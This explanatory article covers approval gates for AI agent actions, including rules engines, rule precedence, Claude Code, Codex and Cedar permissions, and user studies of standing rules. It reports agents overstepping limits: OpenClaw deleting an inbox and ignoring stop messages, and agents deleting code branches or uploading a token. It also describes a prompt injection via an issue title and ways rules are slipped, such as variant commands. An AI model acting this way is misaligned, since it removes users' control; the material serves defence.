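# Human approval of AI agent actions: rules engines, automatic approval and confirmation by phone

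## What happens between an agent's request to act and the action itself?

Human approval of AI agent actions is a safeguard in which software holds an action proposed by an AI agent until a person permits or refuses it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools, so it can send an email, change a file or pay a bill, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks its user by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Outside programming, the usual candidates for approval are payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developers' guide from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists all three as operations that need oversight.

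A small firm might connect an agent to its mailbox, purchase records and bank. When a supplier's invoice for €4,200 arrives by email, the agent opens it, finds the matching order and prepares to pay. The model at the centre of the agent can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to perform one operation. Here the operation is a payment, and the request gives the payee's name and account number, the amount, the currency and the invoice number. Separate software has to pick up the request and carry it out.

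A check can sit between an agent's request and the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how this works under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The agent's host program first gets a list of available operations from each tool server, then sends a call whenever the model requests one. A proxy, which is a program that relays messages between two others, can run between the host and the servers, read each call, and forward it, refer it to a person or block it. An approval gate is a checkpoint of this kind, outside the model, that every tool call must pass before it runs.

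### The states of a request

The payment starts as "proposed", which means the agent has made a tool call but nothing has happened at the bank. The gate's rules engine then compares the call with written rules and returns allow, deny or hold. If two rules conflict, a fixed order of precedence determines which one applies.

Allow means automatic approval, so the action runs without a person approving it first. Most of the accounts agent's actions should be allowed. Opening the email and looking up the order were both tool calls, and if someone at the firm had to approve every such call, doing the accounts by hand would be faster. Deny stops the call. Hold pauses it until a person decides or the request expires. Many products, including Claude Code, label this rule "ask".

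Suppose the gate holds the €4,200 payment. Cloudflare publishes sample code for a similar case, an expense claim. The code validates the claim, which fails at once if the amount is zero or less. It then reports the claim's status as pending and waits for up to seven days. The agent does not have to keep running during the wait, because the system stores the request and can keep it for months. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24 hours.

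Meanwhile, the request has to reach the approver, the person who decides on it, in this case the firm's owner. Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what the action will do, including every detail in the call. For the owner, that means the account number as well as the supplier's name, because a forged invoice may differ from a real one only in the account number. The Claude Code approval prompt reproduced in Anthropic's documentation shows the command, a short description and the possible answers. One answer approves the command and also creates a rule that allows later commands of that kind without asking.

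The approver can learn only so much from any such display. Whoever builds an MCP tool writes its name and description, and Yan points out that no central authority verifies that these fully describe what the tool does. The owner is judging a description of a payment that has not yet been made.

An agent may keep working after the owner refuses a request. In Claude Code, if the refusal includes a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and carries on. A refusal without a comment in the main conversation ends the agent's turn. A comment such as "wrong account number, check with the supplier" could lead to a corrected request, which has to go through the same approval check as the first.

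If the owner doesn't answer, the request expires. A safe gate treats expiry as a refusal, but somebody has to program it to do so. Cloudflare's basic sample waits for an answer and then processes the expense, with no visible check that an answer came. Its sample on timeouts adds the check and raises an error when the time is up.

After approval, the gate forwards the call and the bank's software executes it. Approved and executed are separate states, because the bank can still reject the transfer or the account can lack the funds. The last step is logging. Cloudflare's sample log stores the request's identifier, the decision, who made it, when, and any reason given. It accepts only two values for the decision, approved and rejected, so an expired request leaves no entry. A firm would need that entry too if it wanted to find out three months later why a supplier went unpaid.

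### Why the gate stands outside the model

A simpler arrangement is to tell the agent to ask before acting. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs and chat apps.

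Yue told the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot, which show the agent issuing one command after another, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

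Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier material. Weeks of success on a small "toy" inbox had made her overconfident, and she released the agent on her whole real one, which she later called a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost.

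Some details are less certain than the headlines suggest. Every account relies on Yue's own posts, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) writes that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her mail. Windows Central reports that she lost hundreds of emails, while a conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said she lost her entire inbox. Yue also said she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

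Whichever explanation is right, "confirm before acting" was a sentence in the model's input, and it worked only if the model followed it. Yan concludes from the incident that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction for Claude Code. The surrounding program enforces the permission rules, while instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the program allows. If a gate had held every deletion for approval, Yue would have received a stream of unwanted requests after the instruction was lost, but would not have lost any mail.

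OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a setting under which a command runs only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and the user approves it, if they have asked to be consulted. But according to the security guide that OpenClaw had online in May 2026, commands from a single trusted user run on the host machine without approval prompts by default, until the user tightens the setting. The guide describes this default as intentional. If Yue's installation used it in February, only the model's compliance could have stopped a proposed deletion from going ahead.

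Her stop messages had the same weakness, since they too reached the model as text. Terminating the agent's processes, a control outside the model, ended the episode. Afterwards the agent apologised and told her that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. That rule is another instruction for the model to read, which may well make a repeat less likely but does not block the agent from acting on the mailbox without approval.

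A gate controls only the requests that pass through it. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands and the programs they start, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Similarly, if the agent can open the bank's website in a browser with a saved password, a rule that holds calls to the payment tool gives the firm's owner very little protection.

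### Why an agent may request something harmful

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Applied to the invoice, they look like this:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would approve, for example by paying the supplier's other open invoices as well.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking the live payment system for a test copy.
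- Prompt injection: instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent, for example a line in the invoice that gives a new account number and tells the agent to use it.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, for example by buying computing capacity for itself and booking it as a supplier's bill.

The first of these is the best documented from inside a developer. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to alter a production database. The company attributes all of them to overeagerness. Such actions are a form of overreach, meaning that they go beyond what the user asked for or authorised, and they are hard to catch because nothing about them looks hostile. In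 one case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection has done damage outside the laboratory. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, another coding assistant, whose developers used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note on performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official release, and OpenClaw was installed on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

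Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see misalignment in its own models in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

An approval gate works the same way whatever caused the unwanted action, which is much of its appeal. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, and a transfer of €4,200 to the wrong account is the same tool call whether a forged invoice or a misread digit produced it. The cause matters more to the approver, who is likely to look twice at a payment to a stranger. An overeager payment is harder to spot because it goes to a real supplier for a real debt, and is wrong only because nobody asked for it.

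### What approval adds, and what its designers must decide

Approval stops a single action before it happens. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent can act without reaching anything outside it. According to course slides from UT Austin, a sandbox determines what the agent can touch, while approval determines when it must ask. Undo reverses an action that has already run, if it is reversible. Review afterwards leaves the action in place until someone examines the record and finds the fault.

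These safeguards can replace approval where mistakes are easy to undo. In the mode of Claude Code that reduces prompts, the agent may edit files inside the project folder without any check, because Anthropic relies on version control, which records each change, to let the user review the edits later. The safeguards suit the invoice less well, because a sandbox that blocks payments also blocks legitimate ones, and the firm cannot count on recovering the €4,200 once it has reached a fraudster's account.

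So the owner needs a gate, and has to decide which actions it holds, who reviews them and what counts as approval. If every action waits for an answer, the owner soon stops reading the requests closely, which is known as approval fatigue. But if only payments above €5,000 wait, this payment goes straight through. The reviewer could be the owner, a bookkeeper who knows the supplier, or a model reviewer, which is a second AI model that judges the action in place of a person. If a tap on a notification counts as approval, it shows that somebody was holding the unlocked phone. A fingerprint or face scan narrows down who that was, but the owner can pass either check without having looked at the account number.

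## How does a rules engine decide whether to approve an action or hold it?

A rules engine uses ordinary program logic, with no AI model. It converts the tool call to a standard form and collects the call's attributes, the facts that rules can refer to, such as the amount of a payment. Then it tests each rule and resolves any conflicts between those that match. If no rule matches or an attribute is missing, the version below holds the action and asks the approver.

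```
decide(call):
    action = standard_form(call)
    if that fails: return HOLD
    attributes = collect(tool, arguments, agent, user,
                         environment, history)

    outcomes = []
    for each rule:
        if the rule matches:                 add its outcome
        if an attribute it needs is missing: add HOLD

    if outcomes contains DENY:   return DENY
    if outcomes contains HOLD:   return HOLD
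    if outcomes contains ALLOW:  return ALLOW
    return HOLD        # no rule matched
```

A rule about payments must first check that the call is a payment. Otherwise the engine would hold every email because emails have no payment amount.

### Standard form and attributes

An agent can write the same request in many ways. The amount on the supplier's invoice might appear as 4200, "4,200.00" or, in the German style, "4.200,00". A program that expects a decimal point could read "4.200" as €4.20, and a rule for payments above €500 would not match. So the gate converts every amount, currency and account number to one format before it tests any rule.

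*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an approval gate built around this conversion. In its example, three requests to send one email differ in field order, a trailing space and an empty extra field, and the software converts all three into the same string of bytes. The decision then depends on the converted action, the policy and the state of the system. Identical inputs always give the same decision, so an investigator can replay it after an incident.

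Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and in 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, the gate refused or deferred every action. Fatmi was measuring his own system, but the results suggest that checking rules takes almost no time. The design does not check whether the agent's intention was correct.

In Cedar, a language for writing access rules, every request names a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which holds all other attributes. For the invoice, the principal is the accounts agent, the action is a payment and the resource is the firm's bank account. The context holds the amount and the payee. It also holds attributes of the environment, such as whether this is the live bank or a test copy, and of the history, such as how much the agent has already paid today. PRECINCT's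 *OPA*, the documentation of a small gateway project, describes a gateway that passes on more of the history: the number of requests so far, a risk score and the tools the agent has already used.

The rules engine takes the amount and the account number from the agent's request, but it has to check the firm's records to find out whether the payee is known. If the agent could fill in a "known payee" field itself, an attacker could plant instructions in an invoice that get the agent to mark a fraudulent payee as known. Cedar's security guidance tells developers to keep such data out of attackers' reach. It also recommends identifiers that never change and are never reused, because a new employee called Alice could otherwise inherit the permissions of an earlier Alice. For suppliers, the account number is a better identifier than the name, because a forged invoice that gives a real supplier's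 name with a different account number then counts as a request to pay a new payee.

### Seven rules and five actions

The firm's owner might start with these rules:

1. Deny edits to the agent's own rules.
2. Deny payments to blocked payees.
3. Hold payments above €500.
4. Hold payments to new payees.
5. Hold a payment that would take the day's total above €1,000.
6. Allow payments of up to €500 to known payees.
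7. Hold anything else.

The last line of the pseudocode, "Hold anything else", is outside the loop. If it were an ordinary hold rule, it would match every action, and the engine would never allow anything.

Suppose the agent has already paid out €900 today, and the engine evaluates each of the following actions separately. The table shows the results under two ways of resolving conflicts between rules. The engine either applies the strictest matching rule or stops at the first match in a list that begins with the allow rule.

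| Action | Rules that match | Strictest rule wins | First match wins, allow rule on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier €60 | Known payee up to €500 | Allow | Allow |
| Pay the €4,200 invoice from a known supplier | Above €500; day's total | Hold | Hold |
| Pay a known supplier €300 | Day's total; known payee up to €500 | Hold | Allow |
| Pay €80 to a known supplier that the owner has since blocked | Blocked payee; known payee up to €500 | Deny | Allow |
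| Look up a purchase order | None | Hold | Hold |

The €300 payment would bring the day's total to €1,200, so the owner should see it. With the allow rule first, the engine approves the payment before it reaches the rule on the day's total. It approves the payment to the blocked supplier for the same reason. If the engine took the first match with the rules in their original order, it would give the right answers, because that list happens to run from deny through hold to allow, but the protection would depend on nobody changing that order.

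When the strictest rule wins, the order of the rules does not matter, and an allow rule that the owner saves in a hurry cannot override a hold. However, the owner cannot write an exception as a separate rule. If she wants the agent to pay the €900 rent without asking her, adding "allow the landlord" will not help. She has to rewrite the hold rules to exclude the landlord.

The engine holds a harmless purchase order lookup because no rule mentions it. The owner would soon add an eighth rule to allow lookups in the purchase records. When the engine holds actions by default, a missing rule causes an unnecessary approval request, which somebody notices and fixes. The same gap could lead to a lost payment if the default were to allow. Gumloop, a platform for building agents, initially sets each connected application to "always allow". For most applications, though, it recommends a setting that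 lets the agent read freely but requires approval for writes, deletions and any operation whose risk is unknown.

The firm's most important rule is one that covers changes to the agent's own rules, although none of the five actions involves such a change. An agent that could raise the €500 limit to €5,000 could then pay the invoice without asking for approval. Claude Code stores the rules that users save from approval prompts in a folder called .claude. The user or a model must review writes to that folder unless the user has turned off prompts altogether. Users also can't change the approval mode by asking the agent in chat, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

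### Choosing what to hold

The €500 limit is a proxy for risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. The damage depends on the size of the loss, who is affected and how sensitive the data is, and these don't always go together. If the agent emails the payroll file to a customer, the firm loses no money at first, but it cannot recall the file. A badly worded email to a colleague matters less than the same email to a supplier, which is why Gumloop's standard example of a conditional rule is to ask before emailing anyone outside the company.

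Even reading a file can be risky. Anthropic explains that on Windows, looking up a file on another computer can send the user's login credentials to that computer, so Claude Code in its manual mode holds otherwise harmless read commands that name a network location. Huang and Zhou warn against classifying actions too finely, because the classification becomes a burden to maintain.

The engine needs a limit on total spending as well as on single payments. With only the €500 limit, the agent could pay €4,200 to a known supplier in eight instalments of €500 and one of €200, and the engine would allow all nine. This could happen without an attacker, for example if the agent splits a payment because the bank tool keeps returning errors. The rule on the day's total allows two payments of €500 and holds the next one. That caps unapproved spending at €1,000 a day, but still allows €5,000 over a working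 week, so the firm may want a weekly limit as well. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", with budget caps among the outer layers.

Cedar's rules cannot read files or use the network, so the application has to work out the day's total spending and supply it with every request. If the firm has already spent €500 and two requests for €300 arrive together, each would bring the total to €800 when checked alone, so the engine would allow both and the firm would spend €1,100. To prevent this, the gate has to check the total and add the new payment to it in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

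### Rules in Claude Code, Codex and Docker

Claude Code also applies the strictest matching rule. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and uses the first match, even if a later rule is narrower. For example, if a deny rule covers every aws command, an allow rule for "aws s3 ls" has no effect.

If no rule matches, the result depends on the session's mode. Manual mode usually prompts the user for approval. A mode called dontAsk refuses anything the user has not approved in advance, and bypassPermissions runs almost everything. In auto mode, a model reviewer judges the action. Auto is now the usual starting mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise plans start in manual mode. Deny and ask rules apply in all of these modes, with one exception. On a machine without centrally managed settings, and without a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod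 (a kind of extension) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

The firm's owner could not write her seven rules in Claude Code's own rule format. A rule there can test whether an argument has a particular value, but not whether an amount is greater than 500, and it cannot keep a running total. For tools that connect through MCP, as a bank's payment tool probably would, even the first test works only in deny rules supplied when the program starts. She could hold every payment or have someone write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. The hook could do the arithmetic, then refuse the payment, require confirmation or let it through. According to Anthropic, deny and ask rules still apply when a hook returns "allow", so a faulty hook cannot override them.

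Most of Claude Code's rules deal with typed commands, which are much harder to put into a standard form than payments. The program splits a chain of commands into its parts and requires permission for each. If it cannot fully parse a command, or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user. A rule that denies "git push" still does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing, so the action may go ahead. Anthropic tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. An allow rule can also miss a variant, in which case the program asks the user an unnecessary question.

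OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how Codex handles commands that run outside the sandbox. Each rule forbids a command, asks the user to approve it or allows it, and if several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. Codex splits a script such as "git add . && rm -rf /" into two commands, so a rule that allows "git add" does not also allow "rm -rf /", which would delete everything on the machine. But if the script contains wildcards, variables or redirected output, Codex treats it as one command, and the rule allowing "git add" no longer covers it. By the same logic, a rule against "rm" should not match it either, so protection has to come from the sandbox and the wider approval policy. In Claude Code, deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside others.

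In Codex's format, a rule can include examples that should and should not match it, and Codex checks them when it loads the rules. The accounts agent could do the same. The five actions in the table would be good tests, and would show at once if a new version of the rules let the €300 payment through.

The sample settings in OpenAI (2026) treat internet domains much as the owner's rules treat known, blocked and new payees. They allow the domains OpenAI expects Codex to visit, block unwanted ones such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

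Some products check allow rules before hold rules. Docker's *Permissions*, written for its agent software, gives the order as deny, then allow, then ask. Huang and Zhou recommend the same sequence, with a person deciding on any action that no rule has denied or allowed. Under this order the €300 payment goes out, because it matches the allow rule for known payees and the engine never reaches the rule on the day's total. To get the right result, the owner would have to write the daily limit into the allow rule itself, so that it allows payments of up to €500 to known payees only if the day's total stays within €1,000. Anyone who copies rules from one product to another has to check the order first.

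### General policy languages

Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA) can be used with different agents. An application sends them a request and gets a decision back. *Understanding Cedar policies* describes how Amazon Web Services applies Cedar to agents' tool calls. Conditions can refer to the call's arguments, so a rule for payments above €500 is easy to write.

Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. It denies an action if any forbid rule matches, even if a permit rule also matches, or if no rule matches at all. Cedar can't return "hold", but a gate can work around this by sending two requests. The first checks whether the agent may make a payment without approval and, if not, the second checks whether it may do so with approval. OPA can return values other than allow and deny. In an example from *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* by AI SDK, a toolkit for developers, OPA returns "requires-approval"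 when an on-call engineer's agent tries to use a server management program.

Rules in either language need to be written carefully to handle missing data. If the payment records are offline, the €300 request reaches Cedar without the day's total. The forbid rule on the total then produces an error, and Cedar skips rules that produce errors. The permit rule for known payees doesn't mention the total, so it still matches and Cedar returns allow, whereas the pseudocode above would have held the payment.

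Cedar's designers chose this behaviour deliberately. They argue that if any error led to a refusal, an application that ran well with 100 rules could start refusing every request because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar's source code for version 4.11.0 has no other way of handling errors. The designers' reasoning suits a photo-sharing site, Cedar's usual example, better than a payment system, where a wrong transfer does more harm than a day of refused requests.

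Cedar includes a tool that warns the author when a rule uses an optional attribute without checking that it exists. Adding the check removes the error but does not make the forbid rule safe. The rule "Forbid if there is a total and the payment would take it above €1,000" does not match when there is no total, so the permit rule still allows the payment. The owner needs another rule that forbids unapproved payments when the total is absent. Alternatively, the gate can read the list of errors that Cedar returns with every decision and hold the action if the list is not empty.

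OPA has a similar problem. If a rule needs a field that is missing, its result is undefined, and Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends setting a default such as "allow := false" to turn that into a refusal. The default helps when an allow rule needs the missing field, but if a hold rule needs the total and it is missing, the hold rule doesn't apply and an allow rule that doesn't check the total can still match.

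### What fixed rules cannot express

People often want restrictions that no such rule can capture. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, estimated how often this happens with Claude Code. Developers write instructions for it in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads as ordinary text. Yan collected 481 of these files from public projects in August 2026 and pulled out 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model then judged whether each was a security rule and whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce it. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition and any required approval, without extra code, which excluded hooks.

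The model marked 870 passages as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers, then settled their disagreements. On their strict reading, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The model found every match the practitioners accepted, but only about 35% of its matches were correct. It tended to count a security rule as matched if the rule mentioned a command or file that a permission rule could block, even if the permission rule could not express the security rule's condition.

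Those conditions were of four kinds:

- Circumstances, as in publishing a package only when cutting a release. A permission rule matches the publishing command every time or not at all.
- Content, as in never committing secrets. Permission rules do not inspect what is inside a file.
- Meaning or the state of a system, as in a program that may read one field of a database but never write to it.
- The flow of data, as in letting only calls to a language model leave the network.

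The 4.4% applies to one product and to the rules that Yan's word search found. A check of 50 complete files showed that the search caught about two-thirds of the rules in them. The figure also depends on a strict standard, because Yan did not count a control as a match if it would also stop many safe actions. That standard suits denying actions better than holding them. For example, one instruction says that only the user may merge code into the main branch. A rule can't determine whether the user wanted a particular merge, but holding every merge for the user's approval enforces the instruction, with some unnecessary requests. A secret inside a file is harder to handle this way, since the approver would have to find it too.

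The accounts agent has conditions like this too. The firm can turn "Pay only for goods that have arrived" into a fixed rule if it records its deliveries and the gate can read the record. A person or a model reviewer has to apply "Don't pay if the invoice looks odd", because it can't be written as a fixed rule.

Authorisation is harder still, because whether an action is permitted can change even when the action itself does not. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 scenarios, each of which places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two of them, for example through an active delegation, but not in the other two, perhaps because someone has revoked the delegation. The amount and the recipient are the same in all four. A reviewer that approves everything, or refuses everything, is wrong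 half the time. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186 before discussion.

The researchers tested eight AI-based guardrails on 160 of the contexts. Two of them, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, classified all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. This is unsurprising, since a request for an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive. A rules engine that checked only the tool call would also fail the test, because it would give all four contexts the same answer. The engine also needs attributes for the delegation, its limits and whether it is still in force.

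Where the firm can supply those attributes and write the policy down formally, a model adds little. Jing and colleagues also gave three models 1,215 access requests from public examples written for Cedar and OpenFGA, another authorisation system, and compared the models' answers with the systems' own. Qwen3.5-27B matched 99.1% of them, Safeguard 84.2% and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B 69.4%. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, allowing a user to view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve removed that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

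The same study found that a gate can look strict because it is broken. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to answer in a structured format, and the gate blocked any request for which it got no readable answer. It stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable answers, and only ten of the 80 permitted operations went through. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 permitted operations went through and the gate still stopped every forbidden one.

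A gate that holds actions when data is missing can mislead its owner. If the payment records stay offline for a week, a gate that needs them will hold every payment, and the number of holds will look like careful screening. The owner can find the fault only if the log records which rule matched or which attribute was missing for each hold.

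## Do rules that users set in advance protect them better than asking each time?

The firm's owner wrote her seven rules herself. An administrator, or the company that makes the agent, can also set an automatic-approval rule for everybody. A user can create one by clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt, and some software infers rules from the user's past answers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents.

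A single rule for everybody fits some people badly. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist service, and would not protect one who never wants to share those details. Six of the 21 systems therefore let users write rules in ordinary language. *AC4A* (2026) describes one where the user might ask to grant access to the calendar for July. A language model turns this into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. Another five systems take no rules from the user and predict them from context, such as the user's task.

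A "don't ask again" click is quick, but its scope is easy to miss. If the owner clicks it on the €4,200 payment, the gate has to make an exception to the rule that held it. The exception could cover all payments, all payments to this supplier, or only payments of up to €4,200 to this account number. With the widest exception, a forged invoice next month would be paid without the owner being asked. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary. Of the 16 people in its user study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

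A rule set in advance ought to protect a business owner better than a prompt for each payment. When she writes the rule, she can think about payments in general, without a supplier waiting for money, and she then doesn't have to answer any prompts the rule settles. But she has to decide about invoices she has not seen yet.

### An experiment with three designs

In August 2026, Yan compared standing rules with two alternatives in a study with preregistered main analyses. In sessions of about 11 minutes, 113 people in the United States from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

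Each participant used one of three designs:

- Approval of every action: the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- Model review: a model reviewer let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Standing rules: before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

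| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection of the three designs. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

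The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but it is uncertain whether they saved time. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts under the rules design, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once.

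Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. A firm that asked its staff whether they felt in control of an agent would therefore learn little about how much overreach they allowed.

### Why the rules protected people less

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone decisions. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

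These 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the remaining 199 and approved 133. So 148 overreach actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person had approved them.

Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule that settles future decisions. Choosing "ask me first" blocks nothing by itself, though it sounds cautious. The clearest example is private information, where both of that day's actions were overreach. A "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, yet 23 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

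Participants had understandable reasons to choose "ask". They couldn't predict what would come up that day, and a category such as spending money covered both the airport ride they needed and the lounge pass they hadn't requested. Before the task, Yan had asked each participant about two examples per category. People who gave different answers to the two examples usually chose "ask". But even among those who answered "never" twice or "automatically" twice, only half chose the matching rule.

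Some people also changed their minds when the prompt came. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an example of an overreach action and later received a prompt for that action under an "ask" rule. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

This explains why the rules added so little protection, but not why people with rules did worse than people with none. If everyone had chosen "ask" for everything, they would have faced the same seven overreach prompts as the group that was asked to approve every action. The table shows how often participants approved each prompt.

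| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules ("ask" only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
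| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out anyone who had set the category to "never", and these people might well have refused a prompt too. Their absence could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because across all participants and routes, 60% of overreach actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% under approval of every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions and so judged the prompts more leniently. Yan's data can't confirm this, because the study did not ask participants why they approved actions.

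### How much weight the experiment can bear

This is one study by a single author, with 34 to 44 people in each group. Yan assigned the first participants to designs at random but put all the later ones in the standing-rules group, which had fewer completed sessions. The result was similar for the 94 people who remained when the later recruits were excluded, with standing rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action.

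However, only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. Random assignment would rarely produce groups this uneven if each design were equally likely to be chosen. More people may have given up at the extra step of writing rules, in which case those who finished may have differed from the other groups.

The definition of overreach is also debatable. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which seems mostly harmless. The gap remains when that call is excluded, with participants approving 32% of the other overreach prompts when they were asked about every action and 61% when the prompts came from their own rules.

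No participant stood to lose real money or privacy, which may have made all three groups more permissive. The session was also too short for approval fatigue to build up, so it could not show the main benefit claimed for standing rules.

The experiment also tested only four rules, all very broad. The accounts agent's rules distinguish payments by amount and payee, whereas Yan's participants could only choose one answer for all spending. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that writing rules by itself protects people, but it is weaker evidence about narrow rules that settle most cases in advance.

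### Translating tools into consequences

A rule about "spending money" works only if the gate can identify which tools spend money. A tool called "process_invoice" might record an invoice or pay it. In the experiment, Yan assigned every action to its category by hand. Yan also built a working proxy in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled what each tool could do based on its name, description and list of inputs.

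Yan took 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and had three people independently label each tool's actions. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then tested the model on the other 100. Its labels matched the human labels for a tool's main action 90% of the time, and for the full set of actions 69% of the time. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the full set of actions 72.5% of the time, compared with 43% for a simple search for words such as "delete".

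Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools it should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. That change also raised unnecessary interventions from 4% to 7%. In a separate check, the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, and its action labels for five of them changed between runs.

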